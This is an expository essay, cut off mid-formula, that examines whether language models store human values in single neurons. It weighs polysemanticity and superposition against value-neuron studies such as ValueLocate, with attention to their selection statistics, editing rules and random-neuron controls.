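# Superposition and polysemanticity as objections to storing values in single neurons

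## What it would mean for a neuron to store a value

A value neuron is a unit inside a language model that a study has linked to a human value, such as achievement or respect for tradition. Typically, researchers find a small set of units whose activity differs between text that expresses the value and text that does not, then edit those units and see the model's answers change. Such results make it easy to describe the value as stored in those units. *Understanding How Value Neurons Shape the Generation of Specified Values in LLMs* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), for instance, refers to the "storage location" of a model's values.

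Two properties of neural networks count against saying that a neuron stores a value. The first is polysemanticity, which means that one neuron often responds to several unrelated features (properties of the input, or of the model's own state, that the network represents). The second is superposition, in which a layer holds more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions from which a decoder can still recover them. One feature then usually involves many neurons. "Store" can mean at least four different things, and how much either property weakens the claim depends on which one is meant.

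### Neurons and the residual stream

A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a vector, a long list of numbers, and then revises that vector layer by layer. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each position separately. Both add their result to the vector instead of replacing it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and all the layers communicate through it. In the notation of Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, the stream after layer $i$ is

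$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)},$$

where $a^{(i)}$ is the output of attention, $m^{(i)}$ is the output of the MLP, and $r^{(0)}$ is the vector that the token starts with.

The MLP's output breaks up further, into neurons. Let $x$ be the stream's vector after normalisation, a step that rescales it to a standard size. Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, write the MLP's output as a sum with one term per neuron:

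$$m = \sum_{k} \sigma(w_{\text{in},k} \cdot x)\, w_{\text{out},k}$$

The product $w_{\text{in},k} \cdot x$ measures how far the current vector points along the neuron's input weights. The nonlinear function $\sigma$ turns that measurement into the activation, a single number for how strongly the neuron fires. The neuron's only effect on the stream is to add its output direction, $w_{\text{out},k}$, scaled by the activation. This direction is the same for every text, so only the amount added varies from token to token.

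Llama models, on which much of the value-neuron work runs, complicate the activation a little. As *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) sets out, each of their neurons has a second vector of reading weights, the gate, and the activation is a product:

$$\text{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\,(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x)$$

Swish is a smooth function that stays near zero for strongly negative inputs and passes large positive ones through almost unchanged. Since the second factor can have either sign, such a neuron can add a positive or negative multiple of its output direction to the stream.

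*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes an 8-billion-parameter model with 32 layers, a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions and 14,336 neurons in each MLP layer. In total, 458,752 neurons write into the same 4,096 dimensions. Each layer has 3.5 times as many output directions as the stream has dimensions, so even one layer's directions cannot all be at right angles to one another. Over the whole model, the ratio is 112. Elhage and colleagues did a similar count for an imagined 50-layer model and concluded that neurons in different layers must communicate in superposition.

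### Privileged and arbitrary axes

The reason to expect features to line up with single neurons is geometric. The 14,336 activations of a layer form a vector, with each neuron as an axis. The function $\sigma$ acts on every coordinate separately, so the choice of axes matters. For example, ReLU, the simplest common nonlinearity, replaces negative numbers with zero, so for two neurons it turns the inputs $(1, -1)$ into $(1, 0)$. Rotating the inputs by 45 degrees first gives $(\sqrt{2}, 0)$, which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives $(1, -1)$ instead of $(1, 0)$. Mixing the neurons' coordinates before the nonlinearity and unmixing them afterward therefore changes what the layer computes. A basis is privileged, in the usage that Arora and colleagues follow, when operations of this kind encourage features to line up with its axes, but the nonlinearity doesn't force the network to give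 each feature its own neuron.

In the residual stream even the encouragement is missing. Thrash, Chen and Kolouri (2026), in *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models*, set out the short proof. Pick any rotation $Q$, replace every stream vector $x$ by $Qx$, and adjust the weights to match: $W_{\text{in}}$ becomes $W_{\text{in}}Q^\top$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ becomes $QW_{\text{out}}$. The MLP then computes

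$$QW_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}Q^\top Q x) = Q\,W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}x),$$

because $Q^\top Q$ is the identity. The rotation cancels before it reaches the nonlinearity, and what comes out is the old output, rotated. Llama's normalisation step does not spoil this: it divides by the vector's length, which no rotation changes, and the next weight matrix can absorb its learned scale factors. The result is a model with identical behaviour and entirely different coordinates, so the 1,207th coordinate of the stream has no meaning that the architecture gives it.

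*Privacy from Symmetry* (Yukhimchuk, Shulga and colleagues, 2026) applies the contrast in a privacy scheme. A user multiplies the vectors for a private text by a secret rotation, and a server runs the body of a slightly modified transformer on the rotated vectors without seeing the originals. Inside the MLP, however, the scheme only shuffles the order of the neurons, because a function that treats each coordinate separately commutes with shuffling but not with a general rotation.

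The residual stream's axes are not entirely arbitrary in trained models, because a few coordinates have far larger values than the rest. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, counted 20 to 60 such outliers among the 1,280 dimensions of a typical layer in a 200-million-parameter model. They ruled out the normalisation step as the cause, found strong evidence against rounding error, and tentatively attributed the outliers to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which scales its updates coordinate by coordinate. When they applied a random rotation to a trained model's weights, its loss hardly changed, and models trained with built-in rotations did as well as ordinary ones. The outliers' alignment with the axes therefore appears to be a side effect of training that the computation doesn't need.

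The architecture gives researchers some reason to look for a feature along a neuron's axis. In the residual stream, however, a feature can lie along any direction, so researchers have to find that direction by other means.

### Values as dispositions

It is comparatively easy to test whether a model stores a fact. One can check whether it completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", and a handful of rephrasings will settle most doubts. A value is a lasting tendency to favour some kinds of goals over others across situations, so no single answer reveals it. Most value-neuron studies draw on the theory of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who names six features that all values share. Two of them bear directly on neurons. Schwartz (2022) writes that values transcend specific actions and situations, which separates them from attitudes and norms. They also guide action through trade-offs,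 because almost any act serves some values at the expense of others, and what matters is their relative importance to the person.

*A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) sorts the theory's ten basic values into four higher-order groups.

| Higher-order group | Value | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | Universalism | Understanding and protection for all people and for nature |
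| | Benevolence | The welfare of people close to oneself |
| Conservation | Conformity | Restraint of impulses that would upset others or break norms |
| | Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion |
| | Security | Safety and stability of society, relationships and self |
| Self-enhancement | Power | Control over people and resources |
| | Achievement | Success through competence, by social standards |
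| Between self-enhancement and openness to change | Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself |
| Openness to change | Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge |
| | Self-direction | Independent thought and action |

In Schwartz's theory, the values form a circle. Neighbours such as power and achievement are compatible, and one act can serve both. Values on opposite sides conflict, as self-enhancement does with self-transcendence and openness to change does with conservation. Schwartz also holds that the circle is a continuum in which values blend together, so how many values to divide it into is a matter of convenience. A later version of the theory has 19 values.

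This makes it harder to say what a neuron "for achievement" would be. If the neuron also responds to power, that may not be a fault, since the theorist chose where to draw the border between the two values. A response to Python code would be clearer evidence that the neuron is polysemantic. If a language model shares the circular structure of human values, an edit that strengthens achievement should also tend to weaken benevolence and universalism, so a change in those opposing values does not show that the edit missed its target.

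The usual measure of human values is the Portrait Values Questionnaire. Respondents to the 40-item version read short portraits of people, such as "It is important to her to have a good time" (hedonism), and rate how similar each person is to them, from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". The portraits deliberately omit context. The questionnaire is fairly imprecise even with people. Schwartz gives the 40-item version an average reliability of 0.64, where 1 is perfect consistency, and all ten values were distinct in only 44% of 97 human samples. The corresponding figures for a revised 57-item version are 0.77 and 80% of 90 samples. A researcher who scores a model with the older version and expects to find ten cleanly separate sets of neurons is expecting finer distinctions than that version makes with humans.

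A language model's rating may also reflect the form of the question. Su and colleagues object that a portrait of someone who wants to be rich can prompt a model to give a score without revealing any underlying orientation. Han and colleagues keep the questionnaire but vary its delivery: they average over three prompt templates, add a version with free-form answers that another model scores, and translate the items into Chinese, Spanish, French and Korean. Such variation is close to a requirement because a disposition such as valuing tradition should persist across wordings and languages. Likewise, whatever stores the value in a model should affect its answers under every wording. If editing a set of neurons raises the rating on an English six-point scale without changing the free-form answer to the same item, those neurons affect how the model fills in questionnaires, but there is little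 evidence that they store the value.

### Four claims behind the word "storage"

In ordinary use, to say that a file is in a certain drawer implies that someone who opens the drawer will find it, that emptying the drawer gets rid of it, and that the other files are elsewhere. When the word moves to neurons, it bundles together four claims that need separate evidence:

- An observer who sees only the unit's activity can tell, better than by guessing, whether the model is expressing the value (readability).
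- Changing the unit changes how far the model's behaviour expresses the value (effect).
- The unit serves that value and nothing else (specificity).
- The chosen units carry everything that the model represents of the value, with nothing left over in other places (coverage).

A good decoder can find information in a network even if no later layer uses it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey, grades claims about a feature on six levels for this sort of reason. Representation, near the bottom, requires that some decoder beat a prediction that ignores the activations. Causal deployment, much higher, requires that an intervention on the feature change behaviour "through the claimed pathway". The pathway matters for values because every portrait in Schwartz's questionnaire describes someone who holds the value in question. A neuron that merely made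 the model more agreeable would therefore raise the model's score for tradition, along with the other nine scores, through a pathway that has nothing to do with tradition.

That scale has no separate level for specificity or coverage, but its top level requires an account to predict the results of interventions it was not fitted to, which would probably expose a failure of either. The two are also independent of each other. Ten neurons might respond only to tradition while hundreds of others also carry it, which is specificity without coverage. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) gives a toy example of the reverse, a model with 100 neurons that each represent one feature of Python code and one feature of romance novels. Each feature is represented by exactly one neuron, so coverage is complete, but no neuron is specific.

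Polysemanticity is an objection to specificity. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) defines polysemantic neurons as those that fire for many different unrelated features, so a neuron that fires for both achievement and power would not count, because those values are related. Suppose a neuron fires for tradition and also for legal boilerplate. Its activity is still evidence of tradition, though weaker, and amplifying it may still push answers towards tradition. But it would be wrong to call it a tradition neuron, and editing it would probably change the contracts the model writes as well. Distributed coding, where one feature involves many neurons, is an objection to coverage. The selected neurons may respond only to the value and have a real effect, yet hold a small share of the model's representation of it. Deleting them would then leave much of the value in place.

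Superposition can produce both problems, but it is not the same thing as either. Shi and colleagues show this with two features and two neurons. If each feature starts with its own neuron and the pair of features is then rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features and each feature involves both neurons. The features are still at right angles, and there are no more of them than dimensions, so a polysemantic neuron does not prove that there is superposition. Superposition in a layer also doesn't make every neuron in it polysemantic. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reports that cleanly interpretable and polysemantic neurons often occur in the same layer. The two objections are good reason to doubt a claim of storage until someone has tested the particular neurons, but they are not a substitute for testing them.

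The four claims could be made about any of three kinds of unit: neurons, dictionary features and value directions. Only the neuron, which has an activation and a fixed output direction, is built into the model's architecture. A dictionary feature is one of many directions that a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, learns as it is trained to rebuild the model's activations from only a few of them at a time. A value direction is a single vector in the residual stream that separates text expressing a value from text that does not.

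## How value neurons are picked out and what editing them shows

Most searches for value neurons use activation contrast, which compares each neuron's activity on text for and against a value. Su and colleagues' method, ValueLocate, applies this to Schwartz's four higher-order groups of values. It closely follows earlier work on personality by Deng, Tang and colleagues, *Neuron-based Personality Trait Induction in Large Language Models* (2024). *Controllable Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Neuron-Level Editing* (2026) instead selects neurons by how closely their output directions line up with a value direction.

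### From descriptions to neurons

Su and colleagues first built a dataset, ValueInsight, by having GPT-4o write 640 descriptions of people and 15,000 scenario questions. For each higher-order group, 80 descriptions portray someone who holds the value and 80 portray the opposite. Each description is at least 50 words long, and GPT-4o was instructed not to name the value. The questions, about 3,750 per group, present dilemmas on everyday topics such as family or the environment and ask what the respondent thinks or would do.

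The model under study then receives a description and a question together. The prompt tells it to "forget who you are" and to take on the perspective, tone and attitude of the value described. For each neuron $k$, Su and colleagues add up the activation over all $T$ tokens of the input:

$$m_k = \sum_{i=1}^{T} \sigma(w_{\text{in},k} \cdot x_i)$$

The neuron counts as firing on a prompt if this sum is above zero. Its firing probability $p_k$ is the share of prompts on which it fires, and the quantity that decides selection is the difference between the two kinds of prompt:

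$$\delta_k = p_k^{+} - p_k^{-}$$

Suppose a neuron fires on 56% of the prompts that favour conservation and 52% of those that oppose it. Its $\delta$ is 4 percentage points, above the 3-point threshold, so ValueLocate labels it a neuron for conservation. A neuron with a $\delta$ of −3 points or lower gets the opposite label.

The score does not reflect how strongly a neuron fires, so a sum of 0.1 counts the same as a sum of 50. Su and colleagues also take the sum over the input, which already contains the description. A neuron can therefore qualify by responding while the model reads about a traditional person, regardless of whether it responds while the model writes a traditional answer. Deng and colleagues avoid this second problem by measuring the share of generated tokens on which a neuron is active. They also use a higher threshold, 10 points.

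### What the edits changed

To test whether the neurons matter, Su and colleagues change their activations while the model answers. To strengthen a value, they replace each activation $m$ with

$$\tilde{m} = \begin{cases} \min(0, m) & \text{if } \delta \le -0.03 \\ m & \text{if } -0.03 < \delta < 0.03 \\ m\,(1 + \gamma\delta) & \text{if } \delta \ge 0.03 \end{cases}$$

and to weaken it they swap the roles of the two selected groups. The factor $\gamma$ sets the strength, and the main experiments use $\gamma = 2$.

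The rule suppresses opposing neurons much more strongly than it amplifies favourable ones. A neuron that just passes the threshold on the favourable side has its activation multiplied by 1.06, and even one with a $\delta$ of 25 points gets only a factor of 1.5. A neuron that just passes on the opposing side loses all its positive activation. Much of the effect could therefore come from silencing the opposing neurons, but the main comparison applies both halves of the rule at once, so it can't show how much.

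Su and colleagues score answers with G-Eval, in which a language model rates each answer from 1 to 5 for the presence of the value, and they average ten ratings per answer. They compare ValueLocate with three other ways of selecting neurons, none designed for values. LPIP selects neurons that raise the log-probability of a factual answer, QRNCA uses gradients to find neurons relevant to a query, and CGVST uses gradients at special tokens to find neurons relevant to a task. The scores below are for Llama-3.1-8B on 100 ValueInsight questions per group.

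| Higher-order group | Strengthened: ValueLocate | Strengthened: best rival | Weakened: ValueLocate | Weakened: best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | 4.68 | 4.42 | 2.21 | 2.35 |
| Self-transcendence | 4.60 | 4.30 | 2.30 | 2.50 |
| Conservation | 4.15 | 3.85 | 1.86 | 2.00 |
| Self-enhancement | 4.08 | 3.88 | 1.20 | 1.30 |

Across four models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, ValueLocate had the highest score in 14 of 16 comparisons when strengthening a value and the lowest in 14 of 16 when weakening it. Results were similar on Schwartz's 40-item questionnaire and on ValueBench, a collection of psychological inventories.

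On openness to change, editing the neurons that ValueLocate selected moved the score over a range of 2.47 points. Editing those selected by CGVST, a method built to find task neurons, moved it between 2.35 and 4.42, a range of 2.07 points and more than four-fifths of ValueLocate's. Su and colleagues don't report how many neurons the methods' selections share. If the overlap is small, different sets of neurons can shift the same value, which would count against the idea that one set stores it.

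In a further test, they edited 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 of the selected neurons for each group. The value scores rose steadily as they edited more of these neurons, while editing the same numbers of random neurons produced no substantial change.

Lowering the threshold means editing more neurons, which raises the value score but makes the text worse, as rated by GPT-4o for clarity, fluency and grammar. Su and colleagues chose 3 points because text quality levels off there while the value score is still fairly high. Deng and colleagues chose 10 points in much the same way. This is a sensible way to set up a steering tool, but it doesn't show which neurons are related to the value.

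### How many neurons, and how many by chance

Su and colleagues report that less than 0.4% of the neurons in Llama-3.1-8B are related to values, most of them in the middle layers, around layer 15. They conclude that a small subset of neurons strongly influences the model's values. The percentage is easy to turn into a count:

$$0.004 \times 14{,}336 \approx 57 \text{ per layer}, \qquad 57.3 \times 32 \approx 1{,}835 \text{ in the model}$$

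This calculation assumes a ceiling of 0.4% for each higher-order group in each layer. The true total must be lower, since few layers come near the ceiling. If the four groups shared no neurons, the ceiling for all of them together would be about 7,300 neurons.

How many neurons would pass the threshold by chance? Assume that Su and colleagues split the 3,750 questions for a group evenly, so that each side has $n = 1{,}875$ prompts, that the prompts are independent, and that a neuron unrelated to the value fires on half of them. The standard error of its $\delta$ is then

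$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{1{,}875} + \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{1{,}875}} \approx 0.016,$$

or 1.6 points. A threshold of 3 points is only 1.8 standard errors from zero, and about 6.6% of such neurons would cross it in one direction or the other. That comes to roughly 950 per layer, far more than the 57 that Su and colleagues allow for.

Most neurons therefore can't fit these assumptions. They probably fire on nearly all prompts or almost none, which makes them less likely to be selected by chance. For a neuron that fires on 5% of prompts, the standard error is 0.7 points, and chance would select fewer than one neuron per layer. But if every neuron fired at an intermediate rate of about 11.5% of prompts, chance alone would select 0.4% of them.

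The assumption of independence is also generous, because there are only 80 distinct descriptions on each side and prompts that share a description tend to have the same effect on a neuron. In the extreme case, where the description alone decides whether the neuron fires, the effective sample is 80 per side and the standard error rises to 7.9 points. Using the same questions on both sides, however, would reduce the noise.

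The paper doesn't report how many neurons would pass by chance. Su and colleagues could estimate this from the activations they already have by shuffling the labels "value" and "opposite" among the 160 descriptions, recomputing every $\delta$ and counting how many neurons still pass. The editing results make it unlikely that all the selected neurons passed by chance, because editing such neurons should not move the scores in a consistent direction. But editing a set of neurons can steer the model well even if many of them contribute nothing.

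Something like this seems to have happened with the personality neurons. Deng and colleagues' method selects about 20,000 neurons per trait in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In *DPN-LE*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) edited about 1,400 neurons per trait in the same model and got an average trait score of 9.11 out of 10, against 9.43 for the larger sets. They also show that the number of "trait neurons" depends largely on the criteria the researcher chooses. In layer 12, the mean activation of 21% to 40% of neurons, depending on the trait, differed by more than 0.8 standard deviations between high-trait and low-trait text. With 1,000 pairs of texts per trait, differences that large can't be due to chance. Zheng and colleagues narrowed these to about 70 neurons per layer by also requiring each neuron to be in the top 0.5% by size of difference.

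When a study reports that a tiny fraction of neurons carries a value, the fraction is small partly because of the cutoff. The count also depends on how the study defines firing. Deng and colleagues found over ten times as many neurons as ValueLocate's ceiling allows for one group, even though their threshold was more than three times as high.

### Shifting a readout and shifting an answer

Harada and Hamada (2026), in *Psychological Concept Neurons*, studied personality traits instead of values, but they measured whether an edit that changes the model's internal state also changes its output, which ValueLocate does not measure. They used the 60 short statements of a standard questionnaire for the Big Five traits (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, negative emotionality and open-mindedness). The model had to read a statement and name the trait it describes.

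They first used a probe, a linear classifier trained to predict the trait from the residual stream at the statement's last token. In all the models they tested, the probe's accuracy rose sharply over roughly the first fifth of the layers and then stayed high. To find neurons selective for each trait, they ranked the 60 statements by how strongly each one activated a given neuron and computed Average Precision, which is 1 if all the statements for the trait rank above the rest. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the 1,000 most selective neurons per trait clustered in layers 6–11 and 16–19.

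The sets of neurons for different traits overlapped far less than random sets would. This low overlap is weaker evidence of specialisation than it looks, because if the extraversion statements are at the top of a neuron's ranking, the agreeableness statements can't be there too. Harada and Hamada note that their procedure selects neurons that separate one trait from the rest and would miss neurons that serve two traits jointly.

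They set each of the top 30% of neurons for the target trait to the 99th percentile of its activations on that trait's statements, and set the neurons for the original trait to the 1st percentile. At layer 16, this changed the probe's prediction to the target trait in more than 80% of cases for some traits, and the prediction seldom changed to a third trait. Unlike Su and colleagues, they also tested the two halves of the edit separately. Raising the target neurons worked cleanly by itself, while suppressing the original trait's neurons alone mostly scattered the predictions across the remaining traits.

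The effect on the model's own answer was much weaker. When Harada and Hamada edited the top 30% of neurons across the whole model, the answer shifted to the target trait in up to about half of cases. Extraversion was the easiest to induce. Attempts to induce agreeableness or negative emotionality often produced "extraversion" instead, and attempts to induce conscientiousness or open-mindedness had little effect. When they edited layer 16 alone, the answer almost never shifted to the target trait.

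The result is more striking because these edits are large. Thirty percent of a layer is about 4,300 neurons, and 30% of the model is about 137,600. Forcing 4,300 neurons to extreme values changed what a classifier read from layer 16, but the later layers still produced much the same answer. The probe reads the stream those neurons write to, so it registers the edit even if later layers cancel it or make no use of it. Harada and Hamada suggest that distributed processing elsewhere counteracts the edit. A shifted probe reading alone therefore does not show that the edited neurons control behaviour.

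Even the output test only measures how the model labels a statement. A model can recognise that a statement is about being outgoing without being outgoing itself, and Harada and Hamada say they study how the model recognises and represents these concepts, not how it behaves. Su and colleagues' open-ended dilemmas come closer to testing a disposition such as valuing tradition.

### What a random-neuron control rules out

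If editing 50 selected neurons raises a value score, editing any 50 neurons might do the same. A control that edits 50 random neurons tests this, but only if the edits are equally strong.

It is unclear whether Su and colleagues' random neurons did. They write that they performed the same manipulations on them, but their editing rule leaves every neuron with a $\delta$ between −3 and 3 points unchanged, and by their own count that covers more than 99% of neurons. If they applied the rule literally, the random condition involved almost no editing and its flat scores were guaranteed. If they gave the random neurons the multipliers of the selected ones, the comparison means much more. (Harada and Hamada report no random-neuron control for their edits at all.)

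Editing random neurons with equal strength can also change a model's behavior. In *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models*, Chawla and Dhiman (2026) looked for a neuron that makes a chat character more guarded. They scaled the edits so that each added a vector of the same length to the residual stream. On a five-point scale of interpersonal distance, one of their three model raters gave the unedited replies an average of 1.17, the replies edited through the chosen neuron 2.92, and those edited through three random neurons in the same layer between 1.50 and 1.83. The chosen neuron had a clearly larger effect, but the random neurons produced between a fifth and two-fifths of that effect. Someone who compared the edited replies only with the unedited ones would have attributed the whole increase to the chosen neuron.

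Random controls can also match the size of the edit. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) describes such a control for neurons tied to particular languages. It uses the same number of random neurons in the same layers and moves each by the same number of its own standard deviations as the selected neurons. The control produced about 1% of the selected neurons' effect, which is strong evidence that the choice of neurons mattered. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026), the selected edit beat all five matched random edits in some settings but fell within their range in others, where the paper treats its selection method only as a source of candidates.

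Even a fair comparison with random neurons may not show whether the selected neurons store specific content. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) studied a small model that answers two-option questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while doing the same to 12 random neurons made almost no difference. This would usually be taken as evidence that the selected neurons are part of the model's knowledge of capitals. Yavuz then replaced their activations with those recorded on other capital questions, and the answers hardly changed. The activations were nearly the same for every question. The model depended on these neurons being active, but there was no sign that they carried information about a particular capital, such as Paris.

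ValueLocate's neurons can't be constant in this way, because it selects them for differing between two kinds of prompt. But that difference may have little to do with the value. To check, researchers could run the same selection with otherwise similar prompts on a contrast unrelated to values, such as cheerful and gloomy characters, and see whether editing those neurons also raises the score for conservation. Without such a test, we know only that the selected neurons affect the answers more than random ones, which is weak evidence for a claim about values.

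### The four claims

ValueLocate's evidence for readability is weak for any single neuron. If an observer knows only whether a neuron fired, and the two kinds of prompt are equally common, the best guess about which kind of prompt it was is right with probability $0.5 + \delta/2$. At the threshold of 3 points, that is 51.5%. Combining neurons or using the strength of their activations might be much more informative, but Su and colleagues don't test this. Harada and Hamada show that a linear classifier can identify the trait of a questionnaire statement from the residual stream.

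Effect is the best supported of the four. Su and colleagues both raised and lowered the scores, on four models and three sets of questions, and larger edits had larger effects. Uncertainty about their random control weakens this evidence somewhat, though it is hard to see how a general disturbance would raise a score under one edit and lower it under the reverse.

It is less certain that the edited property is the value. The selection prompts ask the model to play a character, so they may pick out neurons that help it obey the prompt as well as neurons for the value. Both sides of the contrast include an instruction to play a role, so a neuron that responds equally to any role-play prompt cancels out of $\delta$. But a neuron may remain if it carries the instructed attitude into the reply, or if it responds when the role departs from the model's usual manner, as a callous character would.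 The prompts also ask for a tone, so neurons for tone may be selected too. Han and colleagues find that the part of a value's representation that appears only under explicit prompting strengthens compliance with instructions in general. However, the ValueLocate paper's template for plain answers contains no value description. If Su and colleagues used it when they tested the edits, as seems likely, the neurons influence answers even without a value instruction to obey.

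Schwartz requires a value to hold across situations, and the selected neurons may not meet that requirement. *Beyond Static Personas* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated Deng and colleagues' selection separately for each of 30 topics. In a low-dimensional projection, the largest distances between topics for one trait were about as great as the distances between traits. Similar topics gave similar sets of neurons, so the differences between topics were not just noise. The comparison is rough because it uses the most distant topics, but it suggests that many of the selected neurons respond to a trait within a certain subject matter.

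Neither ValueLocate nor the random-neuron control shows whether an edit affects only the value it targets. Su and colleagues report how each edit changed the targeted value group, but not how it affected the other three. They concede that the groups overlap, since enjoyment of life belongs to both openness and self-enhancement, and that they did not evaluate factual accuracy or reasoning. Zheng and colleagues ran such an evaluation for the personality neurons. After Deng and colleagues' edits, accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 75% by 5 to 66 percentage points, depending on the trait and direction. Zheng and colleagues take this as evidence that the neurons serve general knowledge as well as personality.

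That may be right, but the trait itself could also lower the score. With Chawla and Dhiman's guarded character, the model answered "9 times 6" correctly in only one of three trials at moderate strength. In the other two, it dodged the question with replies such as "Who cares about math". Whenever it gave a number, the number was correct. A lower score therefore doesn't show whether the edit damaged an unrelated ability or produced a character who won't use it.

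Most of the existing evidence on coverage suggests that the selected neurons are not the only ones that can affect a value. Harada and Hamada had to edit neurons throughout the model to change its answers, and editing the neurons CGVST selected shifted values almost as much as editing those ValueLocate selected. Yavuz tested for redundancy directly on two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to Simba and from Simba to Scar. He took groups of 12 neurons that could switch the answer from the final name to the intermediate one and tried every subset. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group switched the answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each switch it alone. The test used factual questions and models of 1 to 2 billion parameters, and nobody has run the same exhaustive test on a value.

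## Testing whether a neuron serves only one value

The polysemanticity objection is that a neuron selected for a value may affect that value but doesn't serve it alone, because the neuron also responds to unrelated concepts. Its activity is therefore poor evidence that the model is expressing the value, and editing it changes other things as well.

The claim that a neuron serves only one value has to be checked for that particular neuron. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a neuron for the concept "blue" as one that activates strongly on the word "blue" and stays close to zero otherwise, and that shifts the model's output towards or away from blue things when manipulated. ValueLocate, Su and colleagues' selection method, does not check that a neuron stays near zero on other inputs. A neuron that fires on 93% of the prompts for tradition and 90% of the prompts against it passes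 the method's threshold of a 3-point difference.

How much a neuron's activity shows depends on what else the model is reading. If $F$ means that the neuron fires and $V$ that the passage expresses the value, then

$$P(V \mid F) = \frac{P(F \mid V)\,P(V)}{P(F \mid V)\,P(V) + P(F \mid \text{not } V)\,P(\text{not } V)}.$$

Suppose a neuron fires on 60% of passages that express tradition and 2% of all others. In a dataset where half the passages express tradition, 97% of the passages it fires on express tradition. In ordinary text where only 1% of passages express tradition, that share falls to 23%. The balanced datasets researchers use to select neurons can therefore make a neuron look much more specific than it is in normal use.

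Side effects from an edit don't prove that a neuron is polysemantic if the edit forces its activation to a fixed high value, as Harada and Hamada's did. An edit that moves an activation from $m$ to $\tilde{m}$ adds $(\tilde{m} - m)\,w_{\text{out}}$ to the residual stream. Forcing a fixed high value therefore changes the stream on every text, so even a perfectly specific tradition neuron would add tradition to a cooking recipe. If the edit instead multiplies the activation, contracts don't change when the neuron's activation on them is zero. If the neuron does fire on contracts, they may change, depending on how later layers respond.

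A set of neurons can also be more specific than its members. If 50 neurons all respond to tradition, and each responds to a different unrelated thing as well, their combined activity is a good sign of tradition because the unrelated things seldom occur together. Editing all 50 may still cause many small side effects.

### How to tell what a neuron responds to

The simplest method is to collect the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly and look for a common theme. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) showed how this can mislead. They studied BERT, an early transformer, and treated single coordinates of its final layer as neurons. The sentences that most strongly activated coordinate 221 had one theme in one dataset and a different theme in another. They argue that this happens partly because each common dataset covers only a narrow slice of possible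 English sentences.

"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" reports that a neuron's top examples can suggest a single concept even when the neuron encodes something more complex. It found the same illusion for linear combinations of activations, which are directions that mix many coordinates. A coherent set of top examples is therefore no evidence that a single neuron is a special unit. The neurons in this study were coordinates of the residual stream, and there was little reason to expect them to be special because the architecture does not privilege those axes. MLP neurons might have more coherent top examples than mixed directions do, but researchers who rely on top examples need to compare the two.

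Newer tools write the descriptions automatically. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct* (Dasdan, Shah and colleagues, 2026) used one called Transluce. It collects the examples that activate a neuron most strongly, and a language model trained for the purpose proposes several descriptions. A simulator then tries to predict the neuron's activations from each description, and Transluce keeps the one that gives the best predictions. This is a stricter standard than finding a theme in the examples, although the candidate descriptions still start from them.

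The choice of score matters too. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) gives the example of an image neuron that fires on pets, tested on six images: two dogs, a cat and three animals that are not pets.

| Label | Share of the neuron's firing that fits the label | Share of the label's images on which the neuron fires |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 67% | 100% |
| Cat | 33% | 100% |
| Pet | 100% | 100% |
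| Animal | 100% | 50% |

A neuron that responds to pets could be mislabeled "animal" if we check only that the inputs activating it fit the description, or "dog" if we check only that inputs fitting the description activate it. Asking people whether a description fits the top examples covers only the first check, according to *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), which recommends measuring the correlation between description and activation over all inputs. For a value neuron, this means checking weak and moderate activations, as well as text that expresses the value but doesn't activate the neuron.

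### Ranges of activation

A neuron that responds to several concepts might still distinguish them by how strongly it fires. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) based their method, NeuronLens, on this idea in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*. The neurons they studied are coordinates of the residual stream near the end of the network, not MLP neurons. They tested BERT, DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT), GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-3B on five datasets of labelled text, and treated each label as a concept. Two datasets contain positive and negative reviews. The others cover six emotions, four news topics (AG-News) and 14 kinds of encyclopedia article (DBPedia-14).

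Researchers ranked neurons by average absolute activation for each class and called the top 30% salient. They counted a neuron as polysemantic if it was salient for more than one class. In GPT-2, the salient sets for positive and negative film reviews overlapped by more than 60%.

This is weak evidence of polysemanticity in the usual sense. The ranking doesn't compare classes, so a coordinate with large values on all text ranks as salient for every class. Praise and criticism are also opposite ends of one scale, so a neuron that is active on both may just track how favourable a review is.

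The activations of a neuron on one class roughly follow a bell curve, and different classes often have different averages. If the average for a class is $\mu$ and the standard deviation is $\sigma$, NeuronLens assigns the class the range

$$[\mu - 2.5\sigma,\ \mu + 2.5\sigma],$$

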